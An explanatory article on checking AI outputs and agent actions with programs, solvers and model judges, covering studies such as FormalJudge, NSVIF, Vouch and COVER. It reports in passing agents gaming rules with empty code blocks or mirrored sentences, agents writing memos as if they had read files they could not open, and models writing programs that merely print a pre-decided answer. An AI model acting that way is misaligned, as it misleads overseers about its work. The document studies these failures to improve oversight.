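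- The program that split text into sentences also counted tables and bullet lists as sentences. Among the narrow failures sampled for rules about sentence order, between 33% and 59% were false.
- The program that read the solutions to logic puzzles combined separate pieces of data when an answer contained more than one. This caused 1,051 false failures. Correcting it would raise one model's score on the puzzles from 15% to 59%.
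- The program that read numbered lists couldn't handle some layouts, which accounted for about 27% of the sampled failures on another type of puzzle.

Vasileva fixed the first two of these and the marker fault before calculating the final results, but the list problem remains. Proving that the checkers tested each rule correctly would not have revealed any of these faults, because they arose before the test began.

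The logic puzzles in the earlier version were also misspecified. The clues were meant to determine who owned which pet, but 106 of the 189 puzzles had more than one solution. In one, Alice could have the cat and Carol the fish, or the other way round. The program accepted only the solution its author had stored, so it rejected some answers that satisfied every clue.

All these faults caused false rejections, the only errors that an audit of failed answers can find. Vasileva also reviewed the answers that passed. One rule required a certain number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the passing answers, models met it with empty blocks. Another required the first sentence to have as many words as the last, the second as many as the second to last, and so on. Llama 3.1 405B often met this rule by repeating its opening sentences in reverse order. These answers obeyed the rules as written, so the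 checkers correctly accepted them, but the rules left out some of what a user would want.

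## Can the model write the check instead of giving the verdict?

Writing a checker for every task takes time, and many of the checkers described above had faults. Language models are good at writing code, so a model could write the check and let a program compute the result. Researchers have tried this in three ways. A judge can run code while it reasons, write one program and reuse it for every output, or turn the rules and facts of a case into formulas for a solver. In all three, a program does the calculation, but a model still decides what to calculate and often supplies the data.

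### Running code while reasoning

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small judges, called TIR-Judge, to use Python. The judge writes its reasoning and then a short program. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the judge's text. The judge can do this up to three times before giving a verdict.

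In one example, a judge had to choose the better of two letters to a friend. The letter had to be all in capitals and contain the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge's code counted 58 Os in the first letter and 60 in the second, and found that the second wasn't all in capitals, so it chose the first. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was trained from, counted by reasoning in words and got 23 and 20. It concluded that both letters failed, then chose the second, saying it had more Os, even though it had counted fewer in that letter.

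Access to Python alone was not enough. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on pairs of answers to instructions like this one. In the first column, the judge scored each answer separately and was correct if the better answer got the higher score. Ties counted as half correct, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would get 50%.

| Judge | Scoring answers separately | Comparing two answers |
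|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with Python, no extra training | 34.0% | 60.8% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Python | 73.5% | 84.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited from Python immediately, but the smaller Qwen3-8B needed training to use it. During training, a correct verdict earned the full reward only if the code ran without errors and the answer had the right format. Xu and colleagues report that the trained judge beat strong text-only judges by up to 6.4% when scoring answers separately and up to 7.7% when comparing them. A judge trained on the same data with code disabled did worse on reasoning and instruction-following, but slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to calculate.

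In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added tools to existing judges without training them. A model first decides which tools suit the answers: web search for facts, or a code interpreter for programs and maths. It then reads the tools' results and chooses an answer. If no tool seems useful, the original judge decides.

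The tools helped most with difficult programming problems. Findeis and colleagues paired 310 correct solutions with faulty ones by GPT-4. A judge based on GPT-3.5 chose the correct solution 31% of the time without tools and 71% with them. A judge with a more elaborate prompt improved from 38% to 72%. Without tools, both judges did worse than guessing, perhaps because they preferred GPT-4's style.

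On long factual answers, web search raised a simple GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 63% to 81%. But a better prompt alone raised it to 78%, and adding search to that prompt raised it only two more points. Results for maths were mixed, and on one hard set the best text-only judge beat every version with tools. On easy programming problems, where text-only judges based on GPT-4-type models were already right more than 97% of the time, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Running code can introduce errors, so it is most useful when the judge is often wrong without it.

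### Writing one program for many outputs

A judge that writes new code for every output can make a new mistake each time. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead had GPT-4o write 52 programs that could score any answer. Their system, PAJAMA, works in four steps:

1. The model receives a general criterion, such as readability or relevance, and writes a Python function that scores an answer.
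2. Each program scores both answers in a pair and votes for the one with the higher score.
3. A statistical method estimates how reliable each program is and combines the votes.
4. A small model can then learn to judge from the combined verdicts.

The programs cost about five cents to write, no matter how many answers they later check. Having a model label the same datasets would have cost between $133 and $300. The table compares small models trained on each kind of verdict, with the programs' result first, and guessing would be right half the time.

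| Training data | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Not reported | 40.6% vs 38.4% | 59.5% vs 82.3% |
| JudgeLM | 72.8% vs 82.9% | 57.4% vs 48.7% | 45.7% vs 73.7% |
| PandaLM | 63.3% vs 74.5% | 31.9% vs 42.4% | 58.5% vs 79.6% |

The programs did better only on difficult chat, and only with two of the three datasets. In one of those two cases, both methods did worse than guessing.

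The poor results on reasoning are unsurprising, because the programs mostly measured indirect signs of quality. One criterion rewarded headings and words such as "therefore", which a wrong proof can contain as easily as a correct one. The programs work as written, but they don't measure what the user wants to know.

The same design could suit formal objectives much better, because the program could apply the definition directly, as the one-line check for Pareto optimality did earlier. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala did not test this. A person could also review one program far more easily than thousands of verdicts.

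A reusable program can still be affected by the order of the answers. When the two answers were swapped, PAJAMA gave consistent verdicts 85.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for a judge based on Qwen2.5-14B. PAJAMA's programs score each answer separately, but when the scores are equal, a program votes for whichever answer comes second, which probably explains some of the inconsistency.

### Giving the facts and rules to a solver

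Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, leave the final verdict to a solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas hold. Their example is a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and the rule "If flying, hotel must start on arrival day." An agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge checks the trip as follows:

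1. **The model** splits the request into rules. The total must be within the budget, and if the traveller flies, check-in must not be before arrival.
2. **Ordinary code and the model** collect the facts. Code reads structured data such as prices and dates, and the model answers questions that need interpretation. The result is a list: there is a flight, the total is 750, the budget is 800, arrival is on 16 March and check-in is on 15 March.
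3. **The model** writes the facts and rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving that programs are correct.
4. **The solver**, Z3, evaluates the rules. It finds that 750 is at most 800, so the budget rule holds. But 15 March is before 16 March, so the date rule fails, and so does the trip.

Here the solver only compares two pairs of values and combines the results. It doesn't add the prices, because it receives the total as an input. If an earlier step had calculated the total as 850 instead of 750, the solver would have rejected the budget without detecting the mistake.

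Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on records from seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying judge. The table gives the average accuracy across the seven, calculated from their published results.

| Test | Text-only judge | Judge that writes Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench: following a user's constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: avoiding harmful actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
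| Deceivers: not inventing results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

VitaBench, which covers tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, is the closest of the three to checking formal objectives. On VitaBench, FormalJudge outperformed the text-only judge by 4.9 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the agent.

Zhou and colleagues report an overall average improvement of 16.6% over model judges but don't explain how they averaged it. The 16.6% is probably in percentage points, because the gains over the text-only judge in the table average 17.7 points, while the relative improvement would be about 28%.

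### The reference labels came from other models

Language models supplied the labels used to measure accuracy. According to the study's main text, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged every record three times, and the majority verdict counted as the correct answer. FormalJudge's 74.8% on VitaBench therefore measures how often it agreed with the majority verdict.

This is a serious weakness, because models often make the same mistakes. If the panel misses a broken constraint, a checker that catches it loses a point, while one that also misses it gains a point. The judge being tested, Claude Opus 4.5, was also on the panel. FormalJudge agreed with the panel more often than the text-only judge did, but the scores don't measure how often either was right.

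The appendices describe the labels differently. According to them, Claude Opus 4.5 alone supplied the VitaBench labels, using extended reasoning, and the Agent-SafetyBench labels came from the benchmark's own annotations, with a panel of three models for ambiguous cases.

Zhou and colleagues say the labels for Deceivers came from the design of the test. They deliberately broke some agents' tools and expected an agent to be deceptive if it gave a full answer without mentioning the problem. In one case, an agent couldn't open a file about media ethics but wrote a detailed memo as if it had read it. The text-only judge classified this as honest, but FormalJudge detected the deception.

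These labels are better evidence, but they also favour FormalJudge. Under one of its main rules, an agent is deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantial answer without disclosing any problem, which is almost the same as the definition of the label. The text-only judge had only a general instruction to decide whether the agent was honest or deceptive, so some of the 28-point gain may come from giving FormalJudge a more precise definition.

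### Does a finished record need a proof?

Zhou and colleagues argue that Python checks can't replace formal proofs because a script tests particular cases, while a proof can cover every possible input. They also argue that a script can contain an unnoticed bug, whereas Z3 verifies the logic.

The first reason doesn't apply to the Paris trip. The overseer has one finished record with one total, one arrival date and one check-in date. This line of Python is enough:

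```python
total <= budget and (not flying or checkin == arrival)
```

For the trip above, it returns `False`, and there are no other inputs to cover. FormalJudge's own examples also enter the facts as fixed values. For the Deceivers test, Zhou and colleagues report that they compiled Dafny to Python "for execution speed", so ordinary Python code may have produced those verdicts.

The second reason is only partly right. Dafny can prove that a program meets its specification, but it can't check whether the specification matches what the user asked for. In the Paris example, the user wanted the hotel to start *on* the day of arrival, but the formal rule requires only that check-in be no earlier than that day. If the agent had booked a hotel from 17 March, the traveller would have had no room on the first night, and the solver would still have accepted the trip.

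Proofs over many cases are useful for other tasks, such as checking before a booking program runs that it will stay within budget whatever the prices are. A solver can also help check Pareto optimality when there are too many alternative divisions for a Python loop to try.

FormalJudge outperformed the judge that wrote Python, but the two differed in more than the programming language. The Python judge wrote a script to check the whole record, while FormalJudge asked separate questions and often showed the model only the relevant part of the record. A fairer test would use the same facts and rules in Python and Dafny. If both programs encoded them faithfully, they would always return the same verdict.

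In one experiment, agents received feedback on their failures in ordinary language, Python or Dafny, then tried again. With Dafny, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, more than with ordinary language or Python. This suggests that Dafny made the feedback more useful to the agent, but it doesn't show that Dafny's verdicts were more accurate. The agent also saw the rules, so it could learn to satisfy them without avoiding dangers they didn't cover.

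### Checking each part of an instruction

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, also use Z3, but only to combine the results of smaller checks. Their system, NSVIF, tests whether a piece of writing follows its instructions. A model lists the constraints and writes a formula for how they fit together. NSVIF then generates a Python checker for constraints such as a word limit and asks a language model about constraints such as a positive tone. Z3 uses the formula to combine the answers.

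Su and colleagues tested this on 820 texts, of which 429 broke their instructions. They checked the template texts and created the violations themselves, so the labels did not depend on a panel of models. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1.

| Method | Bad texts accepted (of 429) | Good texts rejected (of 391) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only judge | 347 | 2 | 57.4% |
| Text-only debate between three roles | 117 | 60 | 78.4% |
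| NSVIF, with a model checking every constraint | 81 | 49 | 84.1% |
| Full NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 95.0% |

The text-only judge accepted 81% of the bad texts. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting, and it missed texts that had the right topic and tone but the wrong length. In the last step, the increase from 84.1% to 95.0% came from using Python code for one-off checks, since both versions used Z3.

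The system's F1 score, which balances precision and recall for the texts it accepts, was 94.8%, compared with 69.1% for the text-only judge. With the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 37.3% and the text-only judge 66.6%. GPT-4o-mini sorted at least one constraint wrongly in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it treated an essay's topic as something for Python to check, then wrote a program that looked for the word "education".

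Despite its lower F1 score, NSVIF with GPT-4o-mini accepted only about 28 of the 429 bad texts, compared with about 360 for the text-only judge. (These counts are calculated from the published rates.) Its overall accuracy was also higher, at 60.4% compared with 54.1%. It rejected about three-quarters of the good texts, which would then need another attempt, but an overseer who mainly wanted to stop bad texts might still prefer it.

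### Errors in the translation

When a program does the calculations, many of the remaining errors come from the model that prepares its input. All 23 false acceptances by the full NSVIF occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it to the checker. The changed text satisfied the instructions, so the checker correctly accepted what it received. Ordinary software could prevent this by sending the original text directly.

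A model can also write the wrong rule. In one case, GPT-4.1 added a constraint that wasn't in the instructions, and NSVIF rejected a good text for breaking it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists common mistakes in translating statements into logic. The table applies four of them to the Paris rule, "If flying, hotel must start on arrival day."

| Mistake | Rule that the model writes | Consequence |
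|---|---|---|
| "And" instead of "if" | The traveller flies, and the hotel starts on arrival day | Rejects every trip by train |
| Reversed direction | If the hotel starts on arrival day, the traveller flies | Accepts the faulty trip |
| Added "not" | If the traveller doesn't fly, the hotel starts on arrival day | Accepts the faulty trip |
| "Some" instead of "every" | For at least one traveller who flies, the hotel starts on arrival day | Accepts a group trip in which only one person has a room in time |

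All four rules are valid formulas, so a solver would evaluate them without an error. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that this is a general problem. In several studies, more than 90% of the formulas that models wrote had valid syntax, but their meaning was often wrong. Asking users to clarify ambiguous requirements reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, and proving that a translation is correct remains an open problem.

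*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined GPT-4o's translations of requirements for aerospace systems. In one translation, the model left out the "implies" that connected a condition to its consequence, then built later steps on the faulty formula. The study concludes that models are good at identifying individual facts but struggle to combine them logically.

That finding weakens one of the arguments for FormalJudge. Zhou and colleagues say that models can extract facts but have trouble combining them, so a solver should do the combining. The solver evaluates the combination reliably, but the model still has to write it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors come from splitting up the user's request and extracting the facts.

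### When the program only repeats the model's answer

A model can also decide the result itself and then write a program that only appears to calculate it. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, asked three reasoning models to write programs for problems such as scheduling meetings and solving logic puzzles, and told them to let the program find the solution. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the model still did some of the solving in its reasoning before it wrote the program.

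Most of this work was wasted, because the program then solved the problem again. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 used decisions from the model's reasoning, and 47 of these did nothing but print the model's answer. Forty of the 47 came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one type of scheduling problem.

The hard-coded programs produced correct output only when the model had already reached the right answer. When it had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 hard-coded programs was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched for an answer. When it had reached the right answer, all 26 hard-coded programs passed the output test, so a user who tested only the output would think they worked.

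These models were solving problems, not judging solutions, so the rates may differ for judges. But a judge could take the same shortcut by reading a plan, deciding that it looks valid and writing a program that prints "valid", in which case the verdict would still come from reasoning in words.

Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the details from them cut the text they wrote to solve the problem by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with labels such as Person1 and T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran.

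An overseer could take a similar precaution by having the model write the checker from the rules alone, before it sees the output. Software would then pass the output to the checker, which would also prevent the copying errors in NSVIF. But this can't fix a misunderstanding of the rules. Of the 84 programs that ran their own search after the model had reasoned to a wrong answer, 37 printed the same wrong answer.

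### Testing the programs that models write

A model may write a faulty program, so someone has to test it. One obvious test is to run the program on past cases and compare its results with what happened. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bad program can pass this test. The paper studies model-written simulators, which are programs that imitate a process to predict what would happen if something changed.

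One simulator modeled loan applications. In the records, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. The simulator reproduced all the recorded results, but it always used one day instead of each applicant's actual time. For a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, its result was a full day late.

The researchers' assurance method, Vouch, decides whether to release each answer. It does not need the correct answer to do this. It first checks that the program reproduces the relevant records, then tests the kind of change that the question asks about. For the loan form, it adds an hour to another applicant's time and checks that this changes that applicant's results but nothing earlier. If the program fails, Vouch withholds the answer and stores the failure for later questions.

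The main test used 62 simulators written by Claude models and 7,056 program-question pairs. Independently checked simulators supplied the correct answers.

| Method | Share of questions with a released answer | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| The platforms' own checks | 90.0% | 277 |
| Checking that the program reproduces the records | 85.1% | 207 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

A method can reduce its errors just by releasing fewer answers, so Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also compared Vouch with model judges at equal coverage. They took each judge's most confident approvals until they had as many answers as Vouch released. The next table shows the share of released answers that were wrong, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge. The sample differed for each judge, so Vouch's error rate varies slightly.

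| Judge | Wrong answers from the judge | Wrong answers from Vouch |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the program and the answer | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Reads only the program and the records | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Can also run the program | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The judge could run the program to test it, but did so for only 41.8% of the answers and decided the rest by reading. Vouch runs its tests whenever they apply, and it needed only about 1.5 extra program runs per question.

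Stronger judges might close the gap. Vouch tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several open models, but those samples had at most 101 answers, with no more than four wrong, which is too few to show a difference. Vouch's advantage also came mostly from one of the three systems that generated the simulators, and Vouch withheld 7.1% of the correct answers.

A model wrote each simulator, but Abdul-Muumin and colleagues wrote Vouch's tests, one for each kind of change. Vouch therefore depends on people anticipating how a program might fail. It also depends on records that still fit the rules. When the researchers added one worker to a process, every program failed to reproduce the new records, and Vouch released no answers. A simpler method released an answer only if the program's answer matched one that a model had worked out by reading the rules and records. It answered 47.4% of these questions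 and made no mistakes.

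## Who decides which rules go to a program and which to a model?

The usual advice for combined designs is to write code for every rule that code can check and to use the model for meaning and tone. People can sort the rules once, when they build the system, or a model can sort them as they arrive. The model may mistakenly send a question of judgment to a program, and the mistake is hard to notice because the program still returns a verdict.

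### Code first, and a model for the rest

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) recommends using code to check word limits, file formats and exact phrases when checking software that writes performance reviews and career statements. It recommends using a model for tone, reading comprehension and points of grammar such as the active voice.

In the study behind the advice, four models judged 320 texts, 90 times each, and gave a reason with every verdict. A judge that saw the same text again gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but its reasons often changed. When checking whether a review had at most 200 words, a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. The most common reason accounted for only 19% of the runs on average for this question, compared with 96% when the judge had to count the project examples in a review.

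These figures measure consistency. Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, although a program could have counted the words, so the study does not show how often the verdicts were wrong. A miscount, such as 192 words instead of 185, can change the verdict only when a text is close to the limit. The study does show that a judge's reasons can be a poor audit record. The earlier test of NSVIF is better evidence for sending word counts to code.

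People did the final sorting in this study. A model proposed yes-or-no questions, and experts reviewed them and left out conditional rules such as "If eligible, do X". When X is missing from a text, a judge that sees only the text can't determine whether the employee was ineligible or the software failed to apply the rule. A program with a record of who is eligible could. So whether a rule should go to a program or a model depends on which facts the checker can get, as well as on the rule's wording.

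### What people find when they sort by hand

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) sorted the rules for three kinds of agent by hand and found that code could enforce 42 of 51 customer-service rules, 17 of 18 rules for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 rules for a medical-records assistant, or 74% overall. One of the researchers then wrote a check for each of these 93 rules, which is better evidence that code can enforce them than the sorting alone. About 95% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Models had written the medical rules, so the medical count is weaker evidence about the policies of real organisations.

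The rules that were hard to write as code concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One was "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", which requires someone to interpret what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a version that code can enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That version would turn away a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay". Whether this is acceptable is a business decision, which a model would be making for the company if it rewrote the rule without saying so.

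Even a numerical rule can require interpretation. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, using data from one car's hour-long commute. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The written limit didn't specify whether a run of fast readings was one offence or many, so the programmers had to decide. Even if they all agreed that code can check a speed limit, their programs could still give different results.

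### Can a model do the sorting?

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can sort rules without help. A single rule often contains different kinds of conditions. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgment.

The study used 832 conditions from six collections. Two contained clear cases, and three came from the EU AI Act, guidance by the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a working credit agent. The sixth was written for the study. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus each labelled every condition as either something a fixed procedure could settle exactly from stated facts or something that needed judgment.

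Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the clear cases, every pair of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99. On the 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The lowest score was between GPT-4o, which labeled 41 of the 231 as conditions code could settle, and Llama, which labeled 145 that way. They gave the same label to 53.2% of the conditions, and chance would have produced 41.8%, so κ = (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418) = 0.20.

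A model can make two kinds of error when sorting conditions. It over-claims when it assigns code a condition that needs judgment, and it under-claims when it sends a judge a condition that code could check. Under-claiming wastes money, but over-claiming is more dangerous because the system then certifies something that nobody has assessed. The table gives the rate of each error, with some figures calculated from the published results.

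| Model | Over-claims, regulatory text (of 78) | Under-claims, regulatory text (of 153) | Over-claims, agent rules (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a team couldn't pick a safe model in advance. All four models over-claimed more on the agent's rules, probably because those rules look mechanical. Under one rule, for example, the agent must not set a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read the field, but the agent fills it in, and checking whether the customer consented requires reading the conversation.

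More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulatory conditions, but the answers they newly agreed on were often wrong. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples to the prompt, the share of EU AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across both regulatory collections, the models newly agreed on 71 conditions, but their shared answer was right only 58% of the time. Answering that code could settle each of the 71 would have been right 75% of the time. On the agent's rules, the models disagreed as often as before.

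### How firm are these results?

The reference labels for the regulatory text are uncertain because a language model assigned them. As a check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing any model's labels. The models again agreed poorly, with κ between 0.34 and 0.48, but all of them leaned towards caution. The finding that models err in opposite directions may therefore hold only for rules already split into conditions.

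The evidence for over-claiming on agent rules is even weaker. Of the 24 conditions that counted as needing judgment, 20 were marked for grading by both code and a judge, so a model that said code could settle one of those was partly right. Only four needed judgment alone. GPT-4o over-claimed on three of them and Opus on one.

Most of the models are also old. Rhodes later added a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and it over-claimed on 92% of the 24 conditions. This suggests that reasoning doesn't automatically fix the problem, but it is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which may sort rules much better.

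### COVER, a test for the sorting

Requiring all four models to agree gives little protection when they make the same mistakes, as with panels of judges. On regulatory text, they unanimously assigned 33 conditions to code and were right about 32, but code could have settled 153. On the agent's rules, they agreed on 41 conditions and were wrong about 7. Opus made only 7 over-claims, so the other three models shared every one of them.

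Rhodes therefore looked for a test that didn't depend on the models' labels. In the first attempt, Rhodes had a model write a program for each condition, then compared the program's verdicts with those of a reference judge, another language model. If the two agreed on every case in a set, Rhodes assigned the condition to code.

This failed because a program can match a judge's verdicts even on a condition that needs judgment. If a judge passes every disclosure that contains the word "conflict", for example, a program that searches for that word will always agree with the judge. The test sent 43 of 173 EU AI Act conditions to code, and 79% of those belonged there. But 16 of the 43 raised that figure because the reference judge had given the same verdict in every case, which made it easy to match. On the other 27, the test was right 67% of the time, barely better than the 62% expected from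 choosing at random among such conditions.

The procedure that Rhodes settled on, COVER, tests how the program behaves instead:

1. Several models label each condition. Those that they all assign to code go to the front of the queue, and the rest follow if the budget allows.
2. A model writes a check with two parts: a list of facts to read from the record of the agent's action, and a rule that combines them. At run time, a model fills in the facts and code applies the rule.
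3. COVER rejects the check if the rule only repeats a single fact. A check that asks the model to fill in `disclosure_is_adequate` and then returns that value has left the whole judgment to the model.
4. The facts must come from fields that the agent can't write. This excludes the consent field.
5. Changing a fact must change the verdict in at least one record. Otherwise the check might pass everything.
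6. The verdict must stay the same when software rewords the record without changing its meaning.
7. A condition whose check passes all these tests goes to code. If a check fails a test, lacks a fact or crashes, the condition goes to a judge.

The table compares COVER's tests with simple votes on the credit agent's 73 conditions, 49 of which code could settle.

| Method | Conditions sent to code | Sent there wrongly |
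|---|---|---|
| At least three of four models agree | 53 | 9 |
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 |
| COVER's tests | 20 | 3 |

COVER cut the number of wrong assignments from 7 to 3, but mostly by sending fewer conditions to code. Picking 20 of the 41 unanimous conditions at random would have included 3.4 wrong ones on average. COVER also left a judge to decide 32 of the 49 conditions that code could have settled. So far, the evidence that models sort rules badly is stronger than the evidence that COVER fixes the problem, though the tests used only 36 invented records and a larger trial might show a clearer benefit.

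The tests also miss some faults. One check relied on the model to fill in whether the agent had given restructuring advice. This takes judgment, but the check looked stable because the model gave the same answer each time. Another condition had three parts, and its check covered only one. When COVER sends a condition to a judge, the result depends on how reliable the judge is, and a judge in the customer-service study described earlier could miss nearly every forbidden write.

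Rhodes argues that the sorting has to happen automatically, because an agent may face thousands of outside rules and check them on every action. But Rhodes also insists that the kind of check needed depends on the condition, not on the case. If so, someone has to sort each condition only once, and again when the rule changes. A person could review the credit agent's 73 conditions in a day or so, looking hardest at those on which the models disagree. For an organisation with many thousands of rules, this would take far longer, but it might still be worth doing to avoid certifying things that nobody checked.

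### A combined design in a car

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a checking system called AgentGuardUtil for CAR-bench, a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated car for a driver. The system works as follows:

1. A language model translates the written policy into rules, once, and puts some of them in a form that a program can run. One rule requires the agent to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning.
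2. The agent drafts a reply and a set of actions. Nothing reaches the driver or the car yet.
3. A program works out what state the car would be in after those actions and lists what the policy still requires. Suppose the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the draft only turns on the air conditioning. The program tells the agent to close the first two. If the draft had also opened every window to 50%, it would have to close all four.
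4. Another 25 coded checks, called gates, look for other faults. One rejects any identifier that no earlier tool result contained. Another finds missing facts. If the agent has never looked up the window positions, that gate holds back the air-conditioning command until it does.
5. When a gate is certain of a fault, the agent must revise the draft. When a gate is unsure, a model acting as critic confirms or discards the finding. The critic can't add findings or overrule a certain one.

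The critic can discard a sound warning or confirm a false one, but its limits prevent it from approving a draft that a gate has definitely rejected.

The system ran on 30 hidden tasks, three times each, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. It succeeded in all three runs on 16 tasks, compared with 15 for the organisers' baseline, and at least once on 24, compared with 20. A difference of one task could easily be chance, and the results don't separate the effect of the gates from that of the critic or the extra revisions. Each run used 362,000 tokens instead of 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, a long wait for a driver.

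The results by type of task fit the division of labour better. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on another CAR-bench agent, describes three types: ordinary requests, requests that need a missing tool or fact, and ambiguous requests. AgentGuardUtil succeeded every time on 7 of the 10 tasks with something missing, where code can look up what exists, but on only 4 of the 10 ambiguous tasks. Bouchekir and colleagues point out that code can check that the agent asked a question and the driver said yes, but not whether the agent should have asked.

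The system has two weaknesses as a safety device. If a gate crashes, the system continues as if that gate had found nothing, whereas COVER would use a judge. And if the draft still has definite faults after the last round, the agent revises it once more and the system releases it without another check. This may suit a benchmark that scores finished tasks, but a system that authorises payments should block the action instead.

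A person doesn't have to review the translated rules either, and models often get these wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found structural defects in 37% of the rules that a model extracted from an airline's policy and 13% of those from a retailer's. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that authenticate users. Simple code caught such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. This check can show that a rule will never work, but not that a working rule matches the policy.

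### A purchasing agent, condition by condition

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy 40 office chairs. The order must cost at most $12,000, the chairs must arrive by 30 June, and the chosen offer must be Pareto optimal among those received. The agent must also give the approving manager "adequate disclosure" of any financial tie between the company's staff and the supplier. The finance department wants a low price, the office manager wants early delivery, and the staff want a long warranty. Four offers arrive:

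| Offer | Price | Latest arrival | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11,400 delivered | 20 June | 5 years |
| B | $11,800 delivered | 24 June | 5 years |
| C | $10,900 delivered | 27 June | 2 years |
| D | $9,800 plus delivery, charge not stated | 18 June | 5 years |

A short program can test whether one offer is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone:

```python
def beats(a, b):
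    no_worse = a.price <= b.price and a.arrives <= b.arrives and a.warranty >= b.warranty
    better = a.price < b.price or a.arrives < b.arrives or a.warranty > b.warranty
    return no_worse and better
```

An offer is Pareto optimal among those received if no other offer that meets the budget and deadline beats it. B fails because A is cheaper, arrives earlier and has the same warranty. Whether A and C are Pareto optimal depends on D's missing delivery charge. D beats A if the charge is $1,600 or less, and beats C as well if it is $1,100 or less. D is within budget only if the charge is at most $2,200.

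A program that left D out would pass A and C, and one that treated D's missing charge as zero would reject both. Neither result is justified without the charge, so the program should return "unknown" for A and C, and the agent should ask D's supplier for the figure. Each coded check therefore needs three possible results (pass, fail and unknown), and only a pass should let the order go ahead. The table shows how the work is assigned for each condition.

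| Condition | Who supplies the facts | Who decides | If a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | The supplier confirms the full price, and the finance system supplies the money left | A program | The order waits while the agent asks the supplier or finance |
| Deadline | The supplier confirms the latest arrival date, and the approved request supplies the deadline | A program | The order waits while the agent asks for the date |
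| Pareto test | The supplier portal supplies every offer it has received | A program | The program gives a verdict only if the missing fact can't change it |
| Adequate disclosure | A company register supplies the financial ties, and the mail system supplies the message as sent | A program checks the stated facts, then a model judges clarity | A person decides |

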